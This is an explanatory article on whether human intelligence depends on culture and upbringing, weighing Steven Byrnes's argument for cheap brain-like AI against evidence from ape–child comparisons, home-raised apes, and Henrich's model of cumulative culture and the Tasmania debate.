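# Culture and upbringing as inputs to human intelligence, and whether brain-like AI would need them

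## The argument from the brain and the objection from culture

The argument from the brain, used in forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), holds that far more efficient AI methods are possible and that nobody has found them yet. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, by the usual textbook figure, and learns to speak, reason and earn a living from what one person sees, hears and tries. The largest AI systems train in data centres, on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Critics reply that a brain left to itself would not learn to do much, and that it becomes capable through years of care and teaching in a society that has stored up knowledge over thousands of generations. The dispute draws on research into apes, children, traditional societies and computers, and it affects how quickly and cheaply one should expect AI to improve.

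### Four steps from the brain to cheap AI

In its simplest form the argument runs as follows.

1. An adult human brain runs on about 20 watts.
2. A brain reaches adult competence within one lifetime's experience, roughly the first twenty years of it.
3. So a learning algorithm exists that reaches adult human competence at those costs.
4. So an AI that used such an algorithm would be cheap and fast to train.

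Twenty watts for twenty years comes to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, around a third of what an average American home uses in one year. The AI method in the last two steps is a brain-like learning algorithm, meaning a hypothetical method that learns as the human brain does, with comparable data and computation. Some forecasters express the brain's requirements in computing terms by estimating lifetime compute, which is all the computation one brain does from birth to adulthood.

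Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, defends a strong version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1*. He describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. He argues that anyone who rejects this description still has to explain how the brain's design fits into a rather small genome, and how so little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. People with that same design later invented farming, science and computers, which have no obvious connection with life on the African savannah. Byrnes guesses that an AI of this kind could reach human level on about one consumer gaming chip, with a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022, and he expects training to take weeks. He bases the hardware figure largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs,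 and he concedes that researchers have not found the algorithm after decades of work.

The power figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a brain's power use depends on its cells as well as its algorithm. The same algorithm might need much more power on silicon chips. The brain's evidence about algorithms comes mainly from the claim about one lifetime's experience. That claim concerns sample efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and the objection from culture applies to it.

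### What one brain's costs leave out

A six-year-old who can count to a hundred learned to do so with perhaps a year or two of on-and-off practice, and her brain used very little energy. But she did not work out how to count by herself. Adults recited the words to her and corrected her when she said "twenty-ten", and the words came from people who had settled on a system of tens long before. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that uses this point to argue against predictions of a sudden leap in AI, describes counting to a hundred as a mental tool that nobody would invent in a lifetime without a culture that keeps it up. The history of written numbers makes this claim easier to believe. Europeans used Roman numerals, which have no zero and make arithmetic clumsy, for over a thousand years. Many generations of them had perfectly good brains, yet did not invent the better system that schoolchildren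 now learn early. It reached them through Latin translations of Arabic mathematics in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

Both premises are true of the six-year-old, but they cover only what it takes to copy an invention and leave out the work of the people who made it. The inventions she learned are part of her cultural inheritance: the knowledge, skills, language and tools that people get from others rather than from their genes or their own discovery. Anthropologists call culture cumulative when it improves over generations until no one person could have invented it alone. She acquires her culture through her upbringing, the years of care, conversation, example, practice and teaching.

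Byrnes replies that no outside intelligence ever taught humanity. People built businesses and went to the moon without help from angels, as he puts it, so the brain's algorithm must be able to produce all of this on its own. That is correct, but it changes how much time and how many brains the process requires. One brain takes twenty years with a great deal of help, whereas humanity as a whole had no help and took thousands of generations and a very large number of brains. An advocate of the argument therefore cannot claim both that the algorithm needs only one brain and twenty years and that it needs no outside help.

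However, the objection does not show that a brain-like AI would learn slowly. The cultural inheritance already exists, much of it in writing, so an AI would not have to reinvent counting. Byrnes expects such an AI to learn from people in a loose sense, as people learn from one another. How it would absorb the inheritance, and how long that would take, remain open questions.

Language models already take in culture through pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, in which they learn to predict human-written text. Pretraining is a kind of imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce what demonstrators did or wrote. *Limits to Learning* treats it as the counterpart of a child's copying. Byrnes thinks this comparison is misleading, because a person who hears something puzzling will usually say "huh?" rather than just start repeating it. He compares brain-like AI to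 AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games through self-play (playing against copies of itself), without human examples. *Limits to Learning* objects to drawing lessons from such programs because board games supply practically unlimited practice data, while the world at large does not, since nobody can simulate a harvest or a rocket launch as exactly as a game of go.

### What goes into an adult's ability

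*Limits to Learning* divides learning into biological evolution, a brain's learning during its lifetime, and cultural evolution. A finer division is more useful for estimating what an AI would need, because an AI might obtain some inputs easily and others hardly at all.

| Input | What it gives a child who learns to count to a hundred | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | The learning algorithm, and innate knowledge such as a rough sense of more and less | Evolution, over millions of years |
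| Own experience | Years of handling fingers, stairs and sweets, with mistakes | The child |
| Upbringing | Adults who say the words, listen, correct and keep her at it | Family and teachers |
| Cultural inheritance | The number words, the pattern of tens, the written figures | Earlier generations |
| Present society | Prices, calendars and scores that make counting worth the trouble, and other people who do the harder sums | Everyone else alive |

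Upbringing and cultural inheritance are different things, though they are easily confused. A library holds much of the inheritance but gives nobody an upbringing, and even the most devoted parents cannot pass on a number system that their society lacks. For an AI, the inheritance could be much easier to supply than the upbringing, because computers copy text almost for free, while patient conversation with a human teacher runs at human speed.

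Culture and upbringing also make it harder to compare people with machines. An adult who masters a new card game in ten minutes uses prior knowledge, meaning whatever a learner brings to a new task from genes, earlier experience or culture. She already knows what a turn is, what winning is, and how to count points. A machine that starts without any of this will need more practice even if its learning algorithm is just as good.

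Present society is the easiest input to overlook, because no one person holds the knowledge it contributes. Byrnes's example of what today's AI lacks is the ability to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. People do that in groups, with lawyers, suppliers and customers who know things the founder does not. Byrnes allows for this by also speaking of groups of AIs. Still, including society changes the power estimate, since the eight billion living brains together draw about 160 gigawatts.

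Genes and culture are not independent. *Limits to Learning* argues that natural selection has prepared the newborn human brain to absorb culture quickly. If so, an engineer who copied the brain's learning algorithm might also have to copy the drive to imitate. The essay also claims that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none", a far stronger claim than the example of counting can support.

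### Three meanings of "brains need culture"

People who say that brains need culture may mean quite different things by it.

People who raise the objection from culture may mean that culture supplies facts and skills. For example, a child learns the number words and the rule for counting past twenty-nine from other people. She then knows more, but her mind works the same way as before. If so, a brain-like AI would need access to what people know, much of which it could read at computer speed.

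A stronger claim is that culture supplies ways of thinking. Once a child can count, she can keep the number 57 in mind, tell it from 58, and later build addition and measurement on it. The claim goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, and *(Re)Introducing Vygotsky's Thought* traces it into current research, in which a child's mind develops through shared routines organised by language and culture. *The SocialAI school*, a paper that applies developmental psychology to the design of artificial agents, gives the example of language, which affects how people sort and interpret the world and also makes instruction possible. For AI, the order of learning would then matter, because the learner would have to master tools such as language and number before it could make much use of the rest.

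Another view is that human company triggers normal brain development. Neuroscientists call brain development experience-expectant when it relies on an input that nearly every member of the species receives, such as light or speech. A child without company, as in the stories of feral children, might then fail to count because the abilities that counting requires had never developed properly. *The effects of sociability on exploratory tendency and innovation repertoires*, a paper on wild orangutans, treats the strong influence of social contact on children's mental development as common knowledge, and cites changes in brain structure as well as in skills. This would matter little for AI unless the designers had copied how the brain grows as well as how it learns. In that case, they would have to supply the trigger or remove the need for it.

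These claims could all be true, and they are hard to tell apart because one observation often fits all of them. If a neglected child cannot count, she may never have heard number words, she may never have acquired the habit of using exact numbers, or neglect may have harmed her brain development. Only the first problem could be fixed simply by giving her information.

### The cultural intelligence hypothesis

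Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) proposed the cultural intelligence hypothesis in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* to explain why children learn so much from other people and apes so little. The group included the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who had developed the idea over many years. On this view, humans differ from other apes chiefly in evolved skills for learning from others, which appear early and work as a "bootstrap" for their other abilities. The group expected that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. They contrasted their hypothesis with the general intelligence hypothesis, which holds that larger brains make people better at everything, with more memory, quicker learning, sounder inference and longer plans.

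The rival accounts differ on why the child learns to count and a chimpanzee does not. If Tomasello and Herrmann are right, the main reason is that she grasps that the adult is showing her something, attends to it and joins in. Tomasello's term for what underlies this is shared intentionality. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* quotes him as defining it by collaboration in which the participants share psychological states, such as a common goal. On the general intelligence hypothesis, she learns because she remembers and infers better than the chimpanzee, and she would also outdo it at a puzzle without a teacher.

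Carel van Schaik, a primatologist, uses the same name for a theory about animals in general. It starts from social learning, which covers watching, copying, asking and being taught. Van Schaik and Burkart (2011), in *Social learning and evolution*, reason that if social learning is more efficient than exploring alone, an animal with more opportunities for it should end up with more skills. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, base the theory's evolutionary claim on the large amount of energy brain tissue uses, which means a larger brain benefits an animal only if the animal turns it into useful skills. Social learning makes that benefit more dependable, so species that practise it can evolve larger brains, with humans as an extreme case. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, add that selection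 for social learning should also improve how well an animal learns by itself, which Tomasello and Herrmann's version does not require.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich emphasises accumulated knowledge. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* describes his example of European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia, who often could not even find food where local people had lived for thousands of years. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), which Henrich co-wrote, presents two hypotheses. According to the first, the Cultural Brain Hypothesis, which applies to many species, brains grew because they store and manage useful information, whether an animal finds it alone or gets it from others. The second, the Cumulative Cultural Brain Hypothesis, describes the special conditions for a human-style take-off, in which more knowledge favours brains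 that learn better from others, and those brains allow still more knowledge to accumulate. Childhood lengthens to leave time for learning. When brains can grow no further, partly because large heads make birth difficult, schooling and the division of knowledge among specialists allow knowledge to keep accumulating.

Andrew Whiten, a psychologist who helped to develop van Schaik's version, complained in a commentary on Burkart and colleagues that the shared name can cause confusion, because Tomasello's idea is about what sets humans apart, while van Schaik's could apply to any animal. He also raised a harder problem. If the advantage of social learning is that it spares the learner the work of figuring things out, as researchers commonly hold, then culture might substitute for individual intelligence and weaken natural selection for it. The same doubt applies to the six-year-old, whose counting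 may be evidence that she is a powerful learner or that her culture is good enough for a modest learner to manage it.

Other critics dispute the evolutionary account. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* objects that information can spread only among animals that already live in groups, so the value of shared information does not explain why they accept the serious disadvantages of group life. Even if that is right, a child today still needs other people to learn to count, and the claim about children matters more for AI than the claim about ancestors. The computer scientist Risto Miikkulainen and a co-author find the cultural intelligence hypothesis of limited use. They want any theory of how general intelligence evolved to also predict the conditions under which people could build machines that have it.

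None of the versions directly yields such a prediction, but Tomasello and Herrmann's yields a testable prediction about children. At some age before schooling, a child should deal with space, quantities and causes about as well as an ape does, but already be well ahead of the ape in communicating and learning from others.

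## Apes and children given the same tests and the same homes

### One battery of tests for three species

Herrmann and colleagues tested this prediction on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Uganda, the Republic of Congo and Indonesia. Each participant did sixteen tasks with a human experimenter, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward as it changed places or using a noise to locate a reward. The other six concerned dealing with people, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching someone else solve it.

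| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward that changes places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Comparing amounts after an addition | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to fetch a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **Social tasks, average** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
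| Using someone's cues to find a reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Pointing out the right cup to someone | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Guessing alone would earn 33 or 50 percent on many of the tasks, so the scores mean little on their own. But the odds were the same for all three species, so their scores can still be compared.

The children had a clear lead only on the social tasks, but they should have led on both kinds of task if the general intelligence hypothesis were right. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that a two-year-old deals with objects and amounts about as well as the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees did some six million years ago. Culture changes this later. In their example, spatial orientation, young children prefer the same strategies as apes, while older children prefer those of their own culture, presumably because they have learned its ways of talking about space.

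The averages combine very different results, though. The children beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes but did much worse on the fourth, the one with the stick. Herrmann and colleagues admit that the distinctively human skill may therefore be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. The children were also better at controlling impulses, and in all three species the individuals who were good at this did better on the physical tasks. Impulse control therefore looks like the kind of general advantage that the hypothesis was supposed to make unnecessary.

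The social average depends heavily on one task, learning by watching, which makes up a third of the average but had only three trials. Without that task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to about 20, which is still large.

The age gap is a bigger difficulty, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children two and a half. A defender of general intelligence could say that a toddler who matches a half-grown or adult chimpanzee is well ahead for her age, and equal scores cannot refute that. They do show that after two and a half years of experience, a human brain is not yet better than a chimpanzee's at handling space and quantity, abilities that arithmetic and engineering later build on.

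### A puzzle box for groups

Herrmann's participants worked alone with an experimenter. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) describes what happened when whole groups faced the same puzzle box. Pushing a door sideways uncovered a small reward (stage 1). Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward (stage 2), and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one (stage 3). The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for the animals, and stickers of increasing size for the children. Two individuals could work at the box at once while the others watched.

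After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached stage 3 and four more had reached stage 2. The researchers then trained one female from each of four other groups to solve the whole box in front of her companions, but the companions did not do much better than the first chimpanzees. A group of capuchin monkeys had 53 hours, and two reached stage 2 but none went further. Eight groups of three- and four-year-olds from Scottish nurseries had only two and a half hours. Of the 35 children, 15 reached stage 3, four stopped at stage 2, eight stopped at stage 1, and eight solved none of the stages.

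The chimpanzees wanted the grapes. Many of them poked stalks through the holes that let the smell out, and they always went for the best food available. But they did not help each other. The children gave each other instructions 23 times, such as "push that button there", and handed over stickers they had won on 215 occasions, while no chimpanzee or capuchin did either. Only the children mostly repeated what they had just seen another do. Of the 15 children who reached stage 3, nine had received instruction, 11 had received a sticker and 11 had mostly copied. None of the 11 children without any of this support reached stage 3.

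Dean and colleagues took this to mean that teaching, imitation and generosity caused the children's success. They argued that a clever child might imitate more, but that her cleverness would not explain why other children taught her and gave her stickers. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a child's lack of interest in the box may be the reason others don't help her.

The experiment also lacked a group of children who worked alone. Reindl, Gwilliams, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2020) added one in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*. They gave the same box to 35 children of about the same age as those in the original groups, one at a time, for at most 20 minutes. Nine solved all three stages with nobody to copy. Another 19 did not solve even the first, compared with eight in the original groups, so company may have helped mainly by getting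 children to start. Fifteen children in the original groups solved stage 3. The difference from nine could be chance, though the lone children also had far less time.

So children do not need teaching or imitation to solve this box. Social learning also explains the contrast with the chimpanzees less well than it first seemed to, since about a quarter of the children did alone in 20 minutes what only one of 33 chimpanzees had done in 30 hours among companions. Part of the gap may be due to the experimenter telling the children that the box held three kinds of sticker, each better than the last. Children at an English nursery have also probably handled many buttons and dials, in which case their culture had helped them before the test began. The rest of the gap may well be a difference in individual problem-solving, as the general intelligence hypothesis predicts.

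Victoria Horner, who studies how chimpanzees learn from one another, thinks that Dean and colleagues overstated the difference between chimpanzees and humans. In Discover Magazine's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, she points out that chimpanzees can imitate and be generous, and may even teach a little when they crack nuts. She thinks they are slower to invent and need more demonstrations, so the experiment does not prove that they lack cumulative culture altogether.

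### Good at copying, poor at inventing

In 2005, Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to use a stick to get a reward out of a box. Some of the steps, such as poking the stick into a hole in the top, did nothing. When the box was opaque, both species copied these steps. When it was transparent and the steps were visibly useless, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, but the children kept performing them, which psychologists call over-imitation.

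The chimpanzee seems more intelligent than the child on that task. But many useful techniques include steps whose purpose a beginner cannot see, such as soaking a poisonous root before cooking it. A learner who skips every step she does not understand will eventually skip one that matters. Some theories of human evolution explain children's habit of copying every step this way.

Children do much worse when they have to think of a technique themselves. In a 2011 study, Sarah Beck, Ian Apperly and colleagues gave children a straight pipe cleaner and a narrow tube with a small bucket at the bottom. The solution is to bend the pipe cleaner into a hook and lift the bucket by its handle. Hardly any children under five thought of it, and most did not succeed until about the age of eight. Yet even four- and five-year-olds usually chose the hook when offered a bent and a straight pipe cleaner, and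 most children readily made one after an adult showed them how. Herrmann's children had shown a similar weakness, with fewer than a quarter using the stick to fetch the reward.

Groups of children do not do much better. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* describes a building task with no fixed best answer. The children did not improve on one another's solutions to get beyond what a child could do alone.

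Children are good at adopting a better method when they see one. The chimpanzees in *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* had practised a laborious way of getting a token out of a box, and then watched a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched while the old method still worked, but most did once the researchers made that method much more laborious. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) tried something similar with 167 American children aged three to five, and most switched to the better method.

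In the hook task, a five-year-old can make a hook after one demonstration, but without it she may need three more years.

### Institutions and homes

All these comparisons share a weakness, which is that the children and the apes grew up very differently. The psychologists David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins have argued for years that such studies compare upbringings as much as species. The apes mostly come from institutions, while the children come from homes where adults spend much of the day pointing at things and naming them. Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast, adds that captive apes miss much of what wild apes learn, and that the experimenter is the same species as the child but not the ape.

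The apes that Herrmann's group tested lived in some of the best conditions available to captive apes and had grown up in close contact with human keepers. But such sanctuaries mainly take in orphans, many rescued from hunters or traders, and even a good keeper is a poor substitute for a mother. The children, by contrast, had a parent in the room and had been using language for about a year. The blog Thinking as a Hobby (2008) criticized the experimenters for talking to the children during the tasks when they could easily have stayed silent, and speculated that the children would have done much worse without the talking. Nobody seems to have run the full battery of tests in silence.

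Herrmann and colleagues answered some of these objections. The children were shyer than the apes with new people and objects, so nervousness did not cause the apes' poor social scores. In earlier studies with the same social tasks, apes had performed about equally well with a human and with another ape. A bad start in life that damaged the apes' minds in general should also have lowered their physical scores. But a lack of conversation and joint play could still harm social skills without affecting spatial memory.

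Herrmann and colleagues' comparison with dogs is also less helpful than they suggest. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones, which the researchers link to the selection of dogs for life among people. But pet dogs also grow up in human homes, so their upbringing could explain this pattern just as well.

In reply to the same objection, Dean and colleagues note that researchers have watched wild chimpanzees and capuchins for decades without finding an undisputed case of cumulative culture, so captivity can hardly explain its absence in their experiment. This is a good answer for technology that improves over generations, but a weaker one for whether a chimpanzee can follow a pointing finger, which it might learn in a human home.

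A second problem is that the two-and-a-half-year-old children had already had two and a half years of culture. Their social lead may be partly innate and partly a result of daily practice, and Herrmann's scores cannot separate the two. To do that, an experimenter would have to raise a child without human company, which would be unethical, or raise an ape like a human child, which several families have done.

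### Apes with a human upbringing

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee named Gua into their home with their ten-month-old son, Donald. For nine months they dressed, fed and cuddled the two alike. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they ran tests for twelve hours a day, including tests of memory, problem solving and reactions to tickling, and Gua did better than Donald for a while. She also walked upright sooner, according to Time's *Science*.

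At first Gua was ahead in understanding speech. "No-no" was the first command she learned and "kiss-kiss" the second. According to an account quoted in Isegoria's *Ape and Child* (2006), Donald caught up about halfway through the nine months and then passed her. The textbook chapter *Animal & Human Language* says that by 16 months Gua responded correctly to 95 words, phrases and sentences, including "Give it to Donald". She never spoke a word. The same chapter calls Donald reasonably fluent by 16 months, but *How Animals Communicate* reports that the Kelloggs had no success in teaching him to speak either. Because these accounts of Donald's speech conflict, the experiment is better evidence about understanding than about speech. It also ended before Donald could learn most of what a human child learns from others.

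Keith and Catherine Hayes ran a much longer experiment. They adopted a chimpanzee called Viki a few days after her birth in 1947 and raised her for six years. She imitated actions and was good with toys and tools, but she made hardly any sounds as a baby. She needed five months of training to produce even crude sounds reliably on command, according to ePsych's *Viki Says "Mama"*. The Hayeses shaped her lips with their fingers and rewarded her for anything close to a word, and eventually she could say "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up". Ekström (2023), in *Viki's First Words*, analysed her voice from a 1959 film and found that her "papa" was two clicks of the lips with no vowel. She made the clicks the same way each time, so she had learned something, but it was hardly speech. She recognised about 35 to 40 spoken words but could not combine them, according to *Language Instruction in the Laboratory*,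 whereas a child of six understands thousands.

There are two objections to judging what apes can learn from Viki. First, *How Animals Communicate* argues that speech was the wrong medium, because a chimpanzee's voice is hard to train while its hands are skilful. It gives the example of Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned signs from American Sign Language after 1966. Second, The New York Times (2024) notes that separating these infant apes from their mothers was probably traumatic, so even a home-raised ape does not have quite the same childhood as a loved human baby.

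Kanzi, a bonobo born in 1980, is a better test on the first point. He communicated with lexigrams, symbols on a keyboard, so he did not have to speak. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Bonobos Play Pretend* reports that he came to understand spoken English, followed complex instructions without training for them, and combined symbols to describe new objects. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported testing Kanzi, at age eight, and a two-year-old girl on 660 unfamiliar spoken requests. Kanzi got about 72 percent right and the girl about 66 percent.

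Kanzi may also have had some imagination. Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tested this with a pretend tea party in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*. According to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, an experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to pour one cup back, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He chose the correct cup 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. He was similarly accurate with an imaginary grape. When he could choose between real and pretend juice, he took the real juice in 78 percent of trials, so he was not confusing the two. He was never rewarded in the pretend trials, as Bastos explained to Science Friday (2026), so he cannot have learned the answers from the test.

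Tomasello was not convinced that Kanzi was pretending. He told Newser's *Scientists Say This Ape Had Some Imagination* that he would want to see Kanzi pretend to pour something himself, which two-year-old children often do. The experiments also don't show whether Kanzi's upbringing gave him an ability that other bonobos lack or only taught him enough English to take the test. Kanzi died in March 2025, and the researchers hope to test apes without such an upbringing, according to Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026).

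Studies of home-raised apes rebut much of the rearing objection. A human upbringing makes a difference, since no wild bonobo understands English, and Leavens and his colleagues are right that an ape from an institution is a poor guide to what apes can learn. But the gains stopped early. At eight, Kanzi understood requests about as well as a two-year-old child, but he did not go on to conversation, counting and school as the child did. The apes had care, examples and patient teachers, which in Gua's case were the same as Donald's, but without a human brain these were not enough to produce human intelligence.

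That matters for Byrnes's point about how little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. The evolved difference may be small, but it determines whether a learner can make full use of an upbringing. If the difference is mostly brain size, engineers could make up for it with more computing power. If it is a set of evolved habits, such as attending to what other people mean and copying them even when their actions seem pointless, engineers would have to identify those habits and build them in. We can't tell which from Gua, Viki and Kanzi, because they had both smaller brains and the habits of apes.

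## How knowledge builds up over generations: models, field records and laboratory groups

Human groups have much the same brains, so differences in what they can do are better evidence about culture than differences between apes and children, who differ in both brain and upbringing. Researchers study these group differences with mathematical models, records of societies that gained or lost skills, and experiments in which volunteers pass their work on to the next person.

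### Why copying is not enough by itself

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson built much of the theory of cumulative culture. Their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* treats culture as a second kind of inheritance, which changes over time somewhat as genes do. For example, people make bows in slightly different ways, and their neighbours copy the bows that shoot well. After many generations the usual bow is very good, though nobody planned it.

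Copying does not automatically help a society, though. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a population in which some people put effort into finding out for themselves what works, while others avoid that effort by copying. The copiers do well while they are few. As they spread, more of them copy other copiers, and their information goes out of date whenever conditions change. Eventually they do only as well as the people who find things out for themselves, and the population is no better off than before anyone copied. Boyd and Richerson replied in 1995 that copying can make a whole population more successful if people improve on what they copy. This partly answers Whiten's worry that culture might substitute for intelligence, because somebody still has to make the improvements, or at least recognise them.

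Henrich denies in his book *The Secret of Our Success* that individual cleverness explains why people can live in so many habitats, according to Clarke and Heyes's summary in *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (2016). Boyd takes a more moderate view in *Can technology improve even though people* (2019). He argues that intelligence was important but not enough for people in small villages, with no libraries or laboratories, to devise kayaks and fishing weirs that scientists still find hard to analyse.

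Muthukrishna and Henrich call a society of people who learn from one another a "collective brain". In a 2016 paper on innovation, they argued that most inventions combine existing ideas, improve them slightly or begin as lucky accidents. A society should therefore invent more when more people are in contact, when they copy accurately, and when they try different things.

### An equation for gaining and losing skill

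Henrich (2004) had already put these influences into an equation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Suppose N people in a society learn to make fishing nets, and each tries to copy the best net maker of the previous generation. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, the copying loss. But their results have a spread β, so a few learners surpass her, through luck or a successful experiment.

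The average skill then changes in the following way.

1. Henrich assumes that skill follows a lopsided bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail. On this curve, the best of N people is on average β ln N above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm.
2. The next generation copies that person and typically loses α. Because of the long upper tail, the mean result is a little better than the typical one, by εβ, where ε is about 0.577.
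3. The mean skill therefore changes each generation by −α + β(ε + ln N).

Skill improves when this sum is positive and declines when it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the critical population, N* = exp(α/β − ε). The table shows the result for skills of different difficulty, with the changes per generation in units of β.

| Copying loss divided by spread (α/β) | Critical population N* | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
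|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | about 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

If the pool of learners shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 7 still improves, though more slowly. A skill with a ratio of 8 starts to decline, even though nobody has become less intelligent. People may reinvent the lost technique several times, but it will fade again because there are too few learners to make up for what copying loses. Varied mistakes help, because if all the learners fall short in the same way, the next generation has no better version to copy.

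Henrich had no measurements of α and β for real nets or canoes, so these populations are only illustrations. The shape of the curve also matters, an objection Krist Vaesen takes up in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*. Going from 1,000 people to 4,000 raises the best person's expected lead over the average by about 1.1 standard deviations on Henrich's curve, but by only about 0.4 on an ordinary bell curve. Henrich tried one other curve, the logistic, and got the same pattern, but it has a similarly long upper tail.

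### The argument over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea covered the land route between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived ten millennia later, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool and the simplest technology of any society known at the time. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and fishing spears with several points. They also had snug possum-skin cloaks, while the Tasmanians wore loose wallaby skins and rubbed grease on their bodies, despite the cool climate.

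Their ancestors seem to have had more. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools from later than about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites at around the same time. The Tasmanians refused fish in disgust when Europeans offered it to them.

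Henrich estimates that 4,000 Tasmanians included 800 to 1,000 people who could learn a given adult skill, since men and women did different work and he excludes young children. In his equation, every skill with a ratio above about 7.5 declines when there are 1,000 learners. He rejects the explanation that Tasmania's climate made the missing tools useless. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, has a similar cold, windy coast and similar food, but people there had bows, harpoons, nets and sewn clothes, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with people further north.

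Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute nearly all of this. They argue that there is good evidence that the Tasmanians gave up only one kind of artefact, the bone point, and that making one takes little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building canoes and waterproof shelters, which is harder, although on Henrich's model the hard skills should have been lost first. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes them as crude rafts that women usually towed by swimming alongside. The evidence from fish bones is also doubtful. Henrich himself mentions a suggestion that the bones came from the stomachs of seals.

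Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later in 2016 in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left Tasmania for a separate paper, arguing that the theory did not depend on one case. That may be so, but Tasmania is the best-known example. The islanders' small toolkit still needs an explanation, but there is little evidence that they lost complex skills because there were too few of them.

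The reply is stronger on how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues had objected that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents and do not seek out the best net maker. When everyone in their simulations copied a parent, population size made no difference. Henrich's original paper had covered a mixture, in which learners copy the best person a share p of the time and their parents otherwise. In his equation, this mixture multiplies the rate of change by p but does not change the critical population size.

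However, that equation gives no change when p is zero, so it leaves out any skill lost when children copy their parents. If children lose just as much when they copy a parent, only the learners who seek out the best can be relied on to carry the skill forward, and the critical population could rise to about N*/p, which is double N* if half of the learning comes from parents. So Henrich's result still holds when much of the learning comes from parents, provided that some people also seek out more skilled people. As evidence that they do, Henrich and colleagues cite the Aka, foragers in central Africa, who learn first from their parents and later from great hunters and respected shamans.

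### Do larger populations have better tools?

Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible influence on how complex a society's culture is. Only two found an effect of population size. One compared ten island societies in Oceania. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), compared 40 farming and herding groups. Most of the other studies found that tools varied with how risky the environment was, and that population size had no further effect.

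Henrich and colleagues object that a census is the wrong measure, because the model depends on how many people share information, and hunter-gatherer bands often have wide contacts. The objection is reasonable, but until someone measures those contacts, most of the evidence can't count against the theory.

Simulations can at least show how contact between groups might affect culture. In *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, a simulation of central African foragers, larger populations had more complex culture, and this correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.47 as camps adopted more from distant camps. But such results depend on how modellers define complexity. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) used the economist Herbert Simon's definition, which concerns how much the parts of a thing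 depend on one another, and found that population size mattered much less.

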